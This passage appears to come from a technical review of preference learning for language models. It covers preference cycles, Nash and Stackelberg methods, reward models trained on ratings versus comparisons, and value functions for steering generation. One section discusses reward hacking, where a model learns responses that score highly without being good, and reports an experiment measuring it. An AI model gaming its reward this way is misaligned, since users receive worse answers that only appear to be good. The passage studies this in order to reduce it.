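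Zhang and colleagues tested the method on cyclic sets of preferences they built from the UltraFeedback dataset. One set favoured honesty over truthfulness, truthfulness over helpfulness, and helpfulness over honesty. Their model predicted 100% of the choices correctly, compared with 50% to 63% for a Bradley–Terry model. A single score can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so the test confirms the mathematics but does not show that ordinary data contain such cycles.

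The results on ordinary data are mixed. On RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, the best version of the vector model raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. RewardBench normally has only two responses per prompt, which cannot form a cycle, so most of these gains probably come from something other than the ability to represent cycles, such as the extra flexibility of the vectors.

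The researchers also used both kinds of model to train language models, which they evaluated on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where a GPT-4 judge compares responses with those of a fixed opponent. The vector model led to a higher win rate and longer responses in all 12 comparisons. After the benchmark's correction for length, its win rate was lower in 10 of them.

### Nash learning

A model of pairwise preferences describes a cycle correctly, but it does not tell us which response to write. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, treats the choice as a game between two language models. Each writes a response to the same prompt, and the winner is the one whose response people prefer. The aim is to find the model π whose win rate against its worst-case opponent π′ is as high as possible:

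max over π, min over π′, of P(response from π preferred to response from π′)

In the cycle of three equal groups, a model that always writes A loses two-thirds of the time to one that always writes C. Models that always write B or always write C each lose to another response at the same rate. A model that writes each response a third of the time wins half of its comparisons against any opponent. Against A, for example, its win rate is (1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3) / 3 = 1/2. The even mixture is the solution because no opponent can beat it more than half the time.

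The mixture depends on the sizes of the groups. Pásztor and colleagues show that, as long as no group has a majority, the probability of A is 1 − 2 × (the share of the third group), and the other two follow the same pattern. If the groups make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the population, the model writes A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. The model writes B less often than C, even though B is the favourite of more people. Nash learning finds a mixture that is hard to beat, but that mixture doesn't necessarily represent each group in proportion to its size.

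The Nash solution can also ignore a large minority when there is no cycle. In the joke email example, A beats both other emails with 60% of the vote, so the Nash solution is to write A every time. B, which nobody ranks last, had the highest fitted score.

Halpern and colleagues give a theoretical argument for the Nash solution, which social choice theorists call a maximal lottery. They assume that each person's satisfaction with a response lies between 0 and 1, and that people choose with probability σ(k × the difference in satisfaction), where a larger k means more consistent choices. They judge a method by how many times higher the best possible average satisfaction could be than the average it achieves. For large k, this worst-case ratio is at most about k/2 for Nash learning, and no method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee a lower ratio. For Bradley–Terry scores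 without a drift penalty, the ratio can reach about k, and the known upper limit grows with k². These results cover only the worst case, so they do not establish which method satisfies people more on typical prompts.

Developers cannot list all possible responses and solve the game directly, so they train the model against responses from its own earlier versions, usually with a penalty that keeps both players close to the reference model. When no response beats all the others, the solution is to choose among several at random. This may be welcome for story ideas but awkward where users expect consistent answers.

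### Taking turns and moving step by step

Pásztor and colleagues avoid some of this randomness by having the players take turns, as in Stackelberg games from economics. A leader writes a response, and a follower sees it and tries to write one that people prefer. In the cycle, the follower answers A with C, B with A, and C with B. With groups of 40%, 35% and 25%, the leader writes A, because only 60% of people prefer the follower's answer to A, compared with 65% for B and 75% for C. If the groups are equal, the leader has no reason to choose one response over another.

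The follower is useful when a person can ask for another answer. Suppose someone whose favourite is A keeps asking until A appears. With three equal groups, the Nash mixture produces A within two attempts 56% of the time and within three attempts 70% of the time. If the first response is random and the follower writes the rest, those figures rise to 67% and 100%, because the follower gives every answer in the cycle before repeating one.

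In a test with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings, the leader and a Nash-trained model each won about 61% of comparisons against a model trained with standard reinforcement learning, and were evenly matched against each other. The follower's revisions beat the leader's responses 60.5% of the time. The judge was a preference model trained on HelpSteer2, which also guided the training, so the test measures how well the methods optimize for that feedback more than how much people would like the results. The follower's advantage also requires writing a second response. In a larger test, it raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 35% to 45%, but its accuracy in following precise instructions fell from 72% to 62%.

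Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, propose a procedure that repeatedly replaces the current response. The probability of moving from response x to response y is proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(U(x, y))

where U(x, y) is larger when people prefer y to x. In the cycle, let U be the log-odds and suppose the reference model writes each response equally often. Starting from A, the procedure moves to C 57% of the time, stays at A 29% of the time, and moves to B 14% of the time. After many steps it visits all three equally often, which is the Nash solution again.

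The two solutions also agree more generally when preferences are nearly free of cycles. Koriyama and Liang split U into a part that a single score can represent and a remainder. If the remainder is small, the first step of their procedure is almost the same as ordinary RLHF with each response's average U against the reference model as its reward. The second step adds the main correction for the remainder, and further steps change little. The same holds for a natural way of computing the Nash solution. In the three-way cycle, U consists entirely of the remainder, but a developer whose data are mostly consistent would lose little by using a single score.

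### What this means for a value function

Training a value function makes sense only if a finished response has a definite worth. In the cycle, no response does, because its worth depends on what it is compared with. A, for example, wins two-thirds of its comparisons with B but only one-third of those with C.

We can restore a single number by fixing the opponent and averaging. Zhang and colleagues do this in training by sampling several responses from an opponent model and averaging the log-odds against them. Suppose the opponent is a reference model that writes B 80% of the time, and A and C 10% each. The average log-odds are then:

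- For A: 0.8 × 0.693 − 0.1 × 0.693 ≈ 0.49
- For B: 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.1 × 0.693 = 0
- For C: 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.693 ≈ −0.49

These behave like ordinary rewards, so a value function can learn to predict them. If a prefix leads to A 90% of the time and to C 10% of the time, its value is 0.9 × 0.49 − 0.1 × 0.49 ≈ 0.39.

The value holds only for that opponent. If the reference model instead wrote C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, A would score −0.49, C would score 0, and the same prefix would have a value of about −0.44. Steering creates a similar problem. A model steered by the first set of scores would write A most of the time, and people would prefer C to its responses, even though C has the lowest score. Zhang and colleagues address this in training by using the current model as the opponent and updating it each round. If a value function is trained once and then used for steering,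 its scores still measure improvement over the original opponent.

The score also depends on what the developer averages. Averaging win rates gives the Borda score, which counts a narrow victory over many opponents as much as a decisive one over a few. Averaging log-odds gives much more weight to near-unanimous preferences. In the email example, everyone prefers B to C, so the log-odds are infinite and would outweigh every other comparison unless the developer capped them.

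### How good is a single score in practice?

The case for a single score depends partly on how often real preferences form cycles. Pásztor and colleagues cite reports of cycles in human feedback and in the judgements of language models, but how common they are in ordinary training data is not well established. Most of these data can't be used to find out, because they contain only one label per pair. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, and A scores 1.1 higher than B, which scores 1.1 higher than C. If one labeller judges each pair, the three answers will still form a cycle about 11% of the time by chance. Researchers would need many labels on the same pairs to separate real cycles from noise.

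Voting theory shows that if each person in a large population ranked three responses at random, majority preferences would form a cycle about 9% of the time. Shared tastes usually make cycles rarer, and a cycle is impossible if more than half the people have the same ranking. Cycles become more likely with more responses, but many of them involve responses that are almost equally good, so the choice between them matters less.

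Prediction results also suggest that single scores work reasonably well. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the best possible predictor of individual choices would be right between 73% and 84% of the time. The lower figure applies if labellers agree fully on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, and the higher one if they split in the same proportion on every pair. Reward models with one score per response reached about 72%, which is at most 12 percentage points below the best possible result, and ordinary reward model errors probably account for part of that gap.

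Divided opinion seems a more serious problem for a single score than cycles, because it can make the score misleading even when there is no cycle, as with the joke email or the 20% of people who strongly dislike a response. One possible remedy that keeps scalar rewards is a method, described by Halpern and colleagues, that fits a small set of scoring functions whose combined votes match the observed percentages. Three such functions, one for each group, would reproduce the cycle exactly, and each could have its own value function. Developers would still have to decide which value function should steer the model for a given user.

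## Do reward models learn better from comparisons, from ratings or from both?

When researchers collected ratings and comparisons of the same responses, reward models trained on either kind of label were about equally accurate, and a model trained on both was slightly more accurate. Most of that gain came from the extra information in the second set of labels. In experiments with smaller models, training on both has helped much more, but those experiments rarely gave the models being compared equal amounts of data.

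### The same responses, rated and compared

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to compare ratings with pairwise preferences on matched data. The team, mostly at Nvidia, started from HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 prompts with two responses each. Labellers rated both responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better response and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both responses but could not declare a tie.

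Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements of each pair, and dropped pairs where those three still differed widely or averaged out to no preference. That left 6,766 pairs for training, or about 13,500 responses. The models trained on ratings had about 20,000 responses, which gave them some advantage.

All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. To learn from ratings, a model minimises the squared difference between its prediction and the labellers' rating. To learn from comparisons, it minimises the Bradley–Terry loss. The researchers also tried multiplying that loss by the strength of the preference, m = 1, 2 or 3:

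loss = −m · log σ(r(preferred response) − r(rejected response))

A "much better" pair then counts as much as three copies of a "slightly better" pair.

| Training labels | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Comparisons without strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |
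| Helpfulness ratings, then the same ratings converted into pairs | 92.9 |
| Weighted comparisons, then helpfulness ratings | 92.2 |

The gap between 93.0 for ratings and 92.7 for weighted comparisons is too small to show that either is better. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so scores at this level have a standard error of about half a point. The researchers also saved several versions of each model and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score, so every figure is partly due to luck.

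Comparisons without strength did 1.5 points worse than ratings, so developers who keep only the labeller's choice probably lose useful information. The benefit of including strength also depends on how the loss uses it. An earlier method subtracts m from the score difference inside the logistic function, which pushes the model to score the two responses in a "much better" pair far apart, but this did no better than ignoring strength.

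Training on both kinds of label raised the score to 93.7. The researchers then multiplied the change in the model's weights between the first and second stages by about 1.5, which raised the score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 models on the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024. Some training prompts resembled prompts in the benchmark, but removing them lowered the score only from 93.7 to 93.3.

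The gain from the second stage came from new information. When Wang and colleagues converted the existing ratings into pairs and used those instead, the score stayed at 92.9. The new comparisons recorded differences that the ratings had missed. Labellers consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Overall, though, the preferences closely followed the differences in ratings (a correlation of 0.90), which may explain why the gain was small.

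The same people judged the same responses, but the combined model needed two sets of labels. The study doesn't show whether putting the same extra effort into more ratings would have helped as much. The labellers also saw both responses when they rated them, and had already rated both when they compared them. Ratings of one response at a time, which are most affected by some labellers being more generous than others, might have done worse.

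Collecting real comparisons mattered more for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the language model trained on the new comparisons had a length-corrected win rate of 40.4%, compared with 32.6% for one trained on converted ratings and 38.1% for the original model. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, the win rates were 52.8% with the comparisons and 47.7% with the converted ratings, both below the original model's 55.7%.

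Ratings have an advantage when scores need a fixed meaning. A model trained on them predicts numbers close to the range of 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The 94.1 model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response scoring −15 was equally likely to be the better or worse of its pair.

### Results on a newer benchmark

High scores on RewardBench are no longer a good measure of how well a reward model handles subtle errors. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for nine public reward models on RM-Bench, a newer benchmark that tests whether a model notices small mistakes and ignores style. The nine models scored between 86% and 93% on RewardBench but only 67% to 70% on RM-Bench, where guessing would give 50%. (This is a different team from the one behind the General Preference Model.)

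RM-Bench's hard tasks pair a concise correct response with a detailed wrong one. Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter reward model, trained on HelpSteer2 ratings, got 56.1% of these right, while Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, trained on comparisons, got 46.6%. On the easy tasks, where the correct response is the detailed one, the Skywork model got 89.0% and Nvidia's got 81.0%. This could mean that rating qualities such as verbosity separately makes a model less likely to reward detail for its own sake. But the two models also differ in size and data, and ArmoRM, another model trained on ratings, did no better on the hard tasks than several trained on comparisons.

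### Learning from both at once

Wang and colleagues trained on ratings first and comparisons second. Zhang and colleagues train on both at the same time, with a reward model that has three parts:

- A language model reads the prompt and the response. Its last layer produces a list of numbers, f, called an embedding.
- A comparison head multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results to give one score, w · f.
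- An attribute head does the same with a different set of weights, v_k, for each quality k, and predicts the ratings.

The loss adds a Bradley–Terry term for the comparisons to a squared-error term for the ratings:

loss = −log σ(w · f(preferred) − w · f(rejected)) + Σₖ (v_k · f(rated response) − rating_k)²

Each loss term is an average over its own dataset, and the two datasets don't need to share prompts or responses. Both terms adjust the language model that produces the embedding, so training on ratings also changes the comparison score. "Multi-objective" in the paper's title refers to the several qualities. Pref-CTRL trains its value function on a similar sum of loss terms. Zhang and colleagues published the work at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

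The paper connects the two losses mathematically. The logistic function's slope is never more than 1/4, so small errors in scores cause even smaller errors in predicted choices. If the errors in two scores are unrelated, the average error in the predicted probability is at most

¼ · √(2 · mean squared error of the scores)

If a reward model's scores have a mean squared error of 0.08, its predicted choice probabilities are off by at most 10 percentage points on average. Accurate probabilities don't guarantee accurate scores, however, because an equal error in both scores leaves the predicted probability unchanged.

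One theorem states that a high comparison score guarantees a certain average attribute score:

average attribute score ≥ c · (comparison score) − ε

To prove the theorem, the researchers replace the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared loss and solve for the best weights of each head. They then split the attribute weights into a part in the same direction as the comparison weights and a remainder. The constant c reflects the size of the first part, and ε limits the effect of the second. If c is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, a response with a comparison score of 2 has an average attribute score of at least 0.9. If ε is 3, the guarantee is useless. The theorem assumes that ratings tend to rise with people's preferences. It also treats the embedding as fixed, so it would apply equally to two heads trained separately on the same embedding.

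A second theorem states that joint training makes both heads more accurate. Each labelled example gives some information about the parameters of the shared language model, and adding related labels can only increase the total. With enough data, more information means smaller errors. The same reasoning applies to any additional labels that depend on those parameters, so it does not show that adding ratings is better than adding more comparisons.

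### In and out of distribution

To test the joint model's comparison head, Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, on either 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection. For the joint model, they added HelpSteer2's 20,000 rated responses. They tested on new pairs from Unified-Feedback and on two out-of-domain datasets: HHH-Alignment, which tests for helpful, honest and harmless responses, and MT-Bench, a set of conversations with follow-up questions.

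| Comparisons used in training | Test | Accuracy with comparisons alone | Accuracy with ratings added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Unified-Feedback | 68.8% | 72.9% |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 77.4% |
| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 69.1% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Unified-Feedback | 72.1% | 76.0% |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 73.4% | 83.2% |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 71.2% | 73.4% |

Adding ratings helped on every test, most of all on HHH-Alignment. The smallest gain, 2.2 points, was on MT-Bench, which is outside the training domain, so the benefit was not always larger outside that domain. Three comparison-only models combined scored 73.7% on MT-Bench, slightly better than the joint model.

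The joint model had more data than the comparison-only model in every row, so the table does not directly show that the format of the labels matters. But the joint model with 40,000 comparisons beat the comparison-only model with 400,000 on all three tests. The 20,000 ratings therefore helped more than 360,000 additional comparisons. The number of labels can't explain this, but their quality might. Several people rated each HelpSteer2 response under close supervision, and Wang and colleagues' comparisons of the same responses might have helped just as much. An experiment that added those comparisons instead of the ratings would help to show whether the labels' format or their quality made the difference.

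Zhang and colleagues also made pairs from existing ratings, without collecting new labels, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on both. Compared with training on the ratings alone, this raised the attribute head's RewardBench score from 51.3 to 56.8 with HelpSteer2, and from 50.0 to 56.3 with UltraFeedback. Unlike in the Nvidia experiment, the pairwise format itself seems to help here. Perhaps a large model can already learn the order of two responses from their ratings, while a small one benefits from a loss that directly trains it to get the order right. But the evidence is weak, because the models trained on ratings alone did little better than guessing.

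The attribute head improved more with separately collected comparisons. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 ratings scored 66.0 on RewardBench, and adding 40,000 comparisons raised this to 79.9. When the researchers also trained a small network to weigh the qualities, the score reached 89.0, just above the 88.8 of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same ratings. The two models aren't directly comparable, because the smaller one was also trained on the comparisons and they started from different language models.

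### Resistance to reward hacking

A reward model can be accurate on fixed pairs and still be unsafe to optimise. A language model trained to raise the reward model's score may learn to produce responses that score highly without being good, a problem known as reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by training reward models on comparisons from Skywork and then using them on prompts from Unified-Feedback. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all of Unified-Feedback, scored the results. The researchers used no drift penalty in PPO, which makes reward hacking more likely than in ordinary training.

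With a 2-billion-parameter reward model, joint training gave better results than any alternative, both in PPO and when the reward model picked the best of up to 405 responses. Averaging a comparison model and a separate rating model worked worse than the comparison model alone when picking the best response, so sharing an embedding seems important, at least when the rating model is weak. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, even comparison-only training showed no clear reward hacking, though the joint model still gave better results.

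GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, also compared the trained language models' responses. When the reward models had 40,000 comparisons, it chose the response from the language model trained with the joint reward model over the response from the one trained with the comparison-only model on 75.7% of prompts. When they had 400,000, it did so on 71.3%. Both judges were models, so people may not see as large an improvement.

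The researchers' explanation is that a comparison-only reward model encourages longer and more complex answers at the expense of other qualities. During training with that model, scores for complexity and verbosity rose while those for helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. With the joint reward model, all five rose. However, the joint model's own attribute head produced these scores, so they are not an independent check.

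### Classification instead of Bradley–Terry

Developers can also keep the comparisons and change only the loss. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, a paper later published at ICLR 2025, argue that a reward model often only needs to put responses in the right order. Their alternative splits each pair, labels the preferred response a winner and the rejected one a loser, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a single response. The classifier's log-odds, s, serve as the reward:

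loss = −log σ(s(preferred response)) − log σ(−s(rejected response))

Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this loss changes if we add 10 to both scores, so it sets the zero point at a response that wins half its comparisons. With unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, each response's score is the log-odds of its average win rate. In the example of the emails to the professor, the plain, joking and stiff versions won 70%, 60% and 20% of their comparisons, so their scores would be about 0.85, 0.41 and −1.39. Bradley–Terry gives the same order but different distances between the scores.

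Sun and colleagues compared the classification and Bradley–Terry losses on identical data, using small networks that took embeddings from a language model as input. Publicly available reward models, with errors added, simulated the labellers. The trained models then picked the best of 500 responses, and the same kind of simulated labeller judged the choice. Across six language models and two sets of prompts, classification generally did better than Bradley–Terry, and its advantage held from 5,000 to 40,000 labels. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Human labellers disagree much more often than that, although disagreement isn't always error.

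This is the most evenly matched of the experiments because the number of labels, their source and their cost were the same for both losses, so any difference must come from the training method. But the results apply to small networks on top of fixed embeddings, and the other loss might do better when a whole language model is trained as the reward model.

The argument that order is enough holds for picking the best of several finished responses, but not for steering, which averages rewards over possible endings. Suppose one prefix leads equally often to responses with scores of 0 and 2, and another always leads to a score of 0.9. The first has the higher average, 1.0 against 0.9. If we pass every score through the logistic function, which preserves the order of responses, the averages become 0.69 and 0.71, and the second prefix ranks higher.

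### Comparing responses to different prompts

The classifier does not need pairs, so Sun and colleagues asked whether the two responses in a comparison need to share a prompt. A labeller could instead judge whether a reply about a late assignment answers its prompt better than a poem answers a different one. In theory, such comparisons are easier because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, and labellers make fewer mistakes when the difference is large.

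Suppose the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, and labellers choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. They then pick the better response about 67% of the time. If average quality varies between prompts as much as quality varies between responses to one prompt, comparing responses to different prompts doubles the variance of the difference, and labellers pick the better response about 73% of the time.

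With both losses, 40,000 comparisons between responses to different prompts produced better reward models than 40,000 between responses to the same prompt. The gain was largest when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality, and it mostly disappeared when the researchers built each same-prompt pair from the best and worst of ten responses. The number of labels was the same throughout, so the advantage seems to come from more informative pairs rather than a better kind of label.

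The simulated labellers may make the method look easier than it is. A reward model can score any two responses and compare the numbers, but a person has to read two prompts and decide how to weigh a good poem against a mediocre email. That takes more time and may produce less consistent answers, and the experiments measured neither effect. If people can reliably compare responses across prompts, such comparisons would help value functions in particular, because they give the scores a common zero point.

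## How does a judgement on a finished response become a value for an unfinished one?

A value function learns from many finished responses to predict how well a given beginning tends to turn out. The outcome depends on which model completes the response, since a steered model will usually finish better than the reference model would. Many methods nevertheless use the average score of the reference model's completions, which is easy to learn but can rank two beginnings in the wrong order.

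### From whole responses to single tokens

The exact solution for the best model gives the probability of a whole response, which is the reference model's probability times exp(r/η), divided by Z(x). Steering needs the probability of the next token. We can get it by adding up the probabilities of all responses that begin with a given prefix s. The reference model's own probability of writing s factors out of the sum, which leaves

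π*(s | x) = π_ref(s | x) · E_ref[exp(r/η) | s] / Z(x)

where E_ref[… | s] is the average over the responses that the reference model would write if it continued from s. The probability of the next token is the probability of the longer prefix divided by that of the shorter one, so Z(x) cancels:

π*(token | s) = π_ref(token | s) · E_ref[exp(r/η) | s + token] / E_ref[exp(r/η) | s]

If we define the value of a prefix as

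V*(s) = η log E_ref[exp(r/η) | s]

the rule becomes

π*(token | s) = π_ref(token | s) · exp((V*(s + token) − V*(s)) / η)

V*(s) is the same for every candidate token, so it only makes the probabilities add up to one. The rest of the formula is the reweighting rule given earlier, the reference probability times exp(value/η). A model that follows this rule at every token produces each whole response with exactly the probability it has in the original solution.

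The rescaling here sums over the vocabulary, not over every possible text as Z(x) did. V* is still hard to compute because it averages over all possible endings, but a network can learn to predict that average from samples. The formula holds because adding a given token to a prefix always produces the same new prefix. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, build their steering method on this formula, which they credit to earlier work. They also show that V*(s) is the highest average reward, minus the drift penalty, that any model could achieve from s onwards.

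### Who writes the rest?

Suppose η = 1 and the model has to choose between two prefixes. After prefix A, the reference model writes an ending with a reward of 4 one time in ten and an ending with a reward of 0 the rest of the time. After prefix B, it always writes an ending with a reward of 1.

If the reference model writes the rest, A is worth 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 on average and B is worth 1. The optimal values are

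V*(A) = log(0.1 · e⁴ + 0.9 · e⁰) ≈ log 6.36 ≈ 1.85

V*(B) = log(e¹) = 1

A is now the better choice, because steering raises the probability of the good ending after A from 10% to 86%. The average reward becomes 3.43, and subtracting the drift penalty of 1.58 leaves 1.85.

If the reference model is equally likely to begin with A or B, steering by the optimal values raises the probability of A to 70%, while steering by the reference model's averages lowers it to 35%. Steering by the averages is still much better than not steering. If both methods handle the ending correctly, the reward minus the penalty is 1.51 with the optimal values, 1.26 with the averages and 0.70 for the reference model alone.

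The size of the error depends on η. At η = 10, V*(A) is 0.48, close to the plain average, and B ranks higher. A overtakes B when η falls below about 2, and V*(A) approaches 4, the reward of the best ending, as η approaches zero. The reference model's average is therefore a reasonable approximation when developers penalize drift heavily, but a poor one when they penalize it lightly.

### Regression on sampled endings

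Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, define the value of a prefix as the average reward when the reference model completes it. They justify this with a goal for each token, which is to maximize the average value minus a penalty for changing that token's probabilities. The solution is again the reference probability times exp(value/η). This rule would be best if the method steered only one token and let the reference model finish, but it steers every token. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their goal is more restrictive than the usual one for whole responses.

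To train the value function, the reference model writes responses and a reward model scores them. Every prefix of a response then gets the final score as its target:

loss = ½ Σₜ (V(first t tokens) − r(whole response))²

"Dear" is given the same target as the complete email. The same beginning occurs in many responses, each with its own target, and the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of those targets. For "Dear Professor", this mean is the 1.49 calculated earlier. Long prefixes usually occur only once, so for those the network has to generalise from similar text.

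Mudgal and colleagues call this version CD-FUDGE, after an earlier method. Their alternative, CD-Q, uses the true reward only for finished responses. For an unfinished one, the target is the average of the network's own predictions for the possible next prefixes, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. These targets don't depend on one random ending, and the training responses can come from any model. However, errors in the network's predictions become part of its targets.

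The value function can guide the choice of each token or of a whole block of text. In the blockwise method, the reference model writes K continuations of M tokens each, and the software keeps the one with the highest value, then repeats the process. This resembles best-of-K, in which a model writes K complete responses and a reward model picks one, but the user doesn't have to wait for K complete responses. In a test that rewarded length, blockwise CD-Q with six candidates did about as well as best-of-50, with similar drift from the reference model.

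Results on human preferences were weaker. The researchers trained a reward model on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses, and used it to train the value functions. Steering token by token gave little improvement over the alternatives. Blockwise steering helped substantially, though not as much as best-of-K. Shorter blocks generally did worse.

The value functions' accuracy may explain part of this. A perfect value function would match the reward model on finished responses. The reward model predicted 70.9% of the test comparisons correctly, while both value functions predicted about 63%. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that noise in the training data caused the gap.

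They also used the value functions to steer larger models in Google's PaLM 2 family without retraining, and again did about as well as best-of-K. Those values were for responses finished by the smallest model, but models in the same family apparently finish responses similarly enough for the ranking of blocks to carry over.

### Learning the whole distribution of rewards

The average reward isn't enough to calculate V*, because a prefix that always leads to 0.4 has the same average as prefix A but a different V*. Zhou and colleagues therefore train a network to predict the full distribution of rewards, for example by dividing the possible rewards into bins and predicting a probability for each. For prefix A, it would learn a 10% chance of 4 and a 90% chance of 0. They can then calculate V* for any η without retraining the network.

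A value function trained only on the reference model's text may be inaccurate on the prefixes that a steered model writes. In Q♯, the current steered model therefore writes up to a random point, the reference model finishes the response, and the value function learns from the reward. The process then repeats, with the improved value function steering the model. Because the reference model always writes the ending, the correct value for a given prefix stays the same throughout training, whereas in PPO it changes as the language model changes.

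For mathematics problems, the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The probability p of a correct answer then determines the whole distribution:

V* = η log(p · exp(1/η) + 1 − p)

This rises with p, so the average and the optimal value always rank prefixes in the same order. But steering by the average changes the odds too much when success is common and too little when it is rare. Suppose η = 0.1. If one token always leads to a correct answer and another does so half the time, the optimal values double the odds of the better token, while the averages multiply them by 148. If the chances of success are instead 1% and 0.1%, the optimal values multiply the odds by 9.6 and the averages by only 1.09.

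This fits the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where Q♯ was more accurate than Controlled Decoding and a similar method and drifted less from the reference model. In other tests, a value function with 1 billion parameters improved a language model with 70 billion parameters.

### Why a reward model misjudges unfinished responses

Khanov and colleagues (2024) proposed ARGS, which avoids training a value function by applying an ordinary reward model to each unfinished response. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model trained on finished responses may give unfinished ones any score. The Bradley–Terry loss contains only the scores of finished responses, so changing the score of an unfinished one doesn't change the loss. A reward model could score every unfinished response 0 and still fit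 the comparisons perfectly, in which case steering would have no effect until the last token.

Real reward models are neural networks that generalise from finished text to similar unfinished text, so their scores for unfinished text are unlikely to be completely arbitrary. These scores can still be misleading, because reward models have learned to judge complete answers. A reward model may give "Dear Professor" a low score because it is useless as a complete answer, even though it is a good start to an email.

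Rashid and colleagues propose a repair called PARGS, which trains the reward model on prefixes too. They cut both responses in a comparison after the same number of tokens, i, and assume that the preferred response also has the better beginning:

loss = −log σ(r(first i tokens of preferred) − r(first i tokens of rejected))

Any single prefix's label may be wrong, because a bad response can begin well. But with unlimited data, the difference between two prefixes' scores determines the probability that a response beginning with one would beat a response beginning with the other. That probability depends on how the responses in the dataset ended.

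They compared the methods by the average score a separate reward model gave to 100 responses. The base models were GPT-2 large for summaries, Llama 2 7B for dialogue and Zephyr 7B for general instructions.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
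| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| Best of ten responses | 2.2 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

ARGS did much better than no steering on summaries, so its reward model must have given useful scores to prefixes despite the proof. PARGS did better still. On dialogue, ARGS and PARGS differed by less than the standard error of about 0.2, and picking the best of ten finished responses beat every form of steering by a wide margin. When a reward model scores finished responses well, steering by predictions from unfinished ones gives clearly worse results than choosing among finished ones.

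Steering can require less computation than writing ten responses, though. PARGS scores ten candidate tokens at each step, which added 47% to the computation for generation with Llama 2 7B and a much smaller reward model, while writing ten responses adds 900%. With GPT-2 large, which is closer in size to the reward model, PARGS added 430%.

Rashid and colleagues also show that PARGS doesn't reproduce the best model for whole responses. They regard the exact rule as impractical because it requires sums over every possible ending, but Q♯ approximates it by estimating those sums from samples.

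### Scoring a prefix by its best ending

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by much of the PARGS team, shows that PARGS and Controlled Decoding can each score the beginning of the best response lower than the beginning of a worse one.

We can apply the paper's three-comparison example for PARGS to the emails. Suppose "Dear Professor" begins the best email and two bad ones, while "Hello" begins a mediocre one. The best email beats the mediocre one, which beats both bad ones. "Dear Professor" wins only one of its three comparisons with "Hello", so PARGS scores it 0.69 lower than "Hello".

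For Controlled Decoding, the researchers imagine one prefix that leads equally often to rewards of 6 and −6, and another that always leads to 4. The method ranks the second prefix higher because its average reward is 4 rather than 0, even though only the first can lead to the best response. The optimal penalised values at η = 1 are 5.31 for the first prefix and 4 for the second, which is the order the researchers want.

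FaRMA gives each prefix the reward of its best possible ending. It trains a network to make the value of a prefix equal to the highest value among the prefixes one token longer. The network also scores every possible next token in a single run, whereas most earlier methods need a separate run for each candidate. On a summarisation task, this reduced the average time per response from 19.4 seconds to 3.0.

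The researchers argue that a value function shouldn't depend on the reference model, since that is the model developers want to improve. This is hard to reconcile with a drift penalty. If the reference model wrote the ending worth 4 only once in a million times after prefix A, FaRMA would still assign A a value of 4. The optimal value at η = 1 would be almost zero, because even the steered model would reach that ending only about once in 18,000 times. The value of the best ending is the right value for a prefix only when there is no drift penalty and the steered model can reliably find that ending.

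### The token scores inside a DPO model

A model trained with DPO already contains values for unfinished responses. If we take the logarithm of the steering rule, we get

η log[π*(token | s) / π_ref(token | s)] = V*(s + token) − V*(s)

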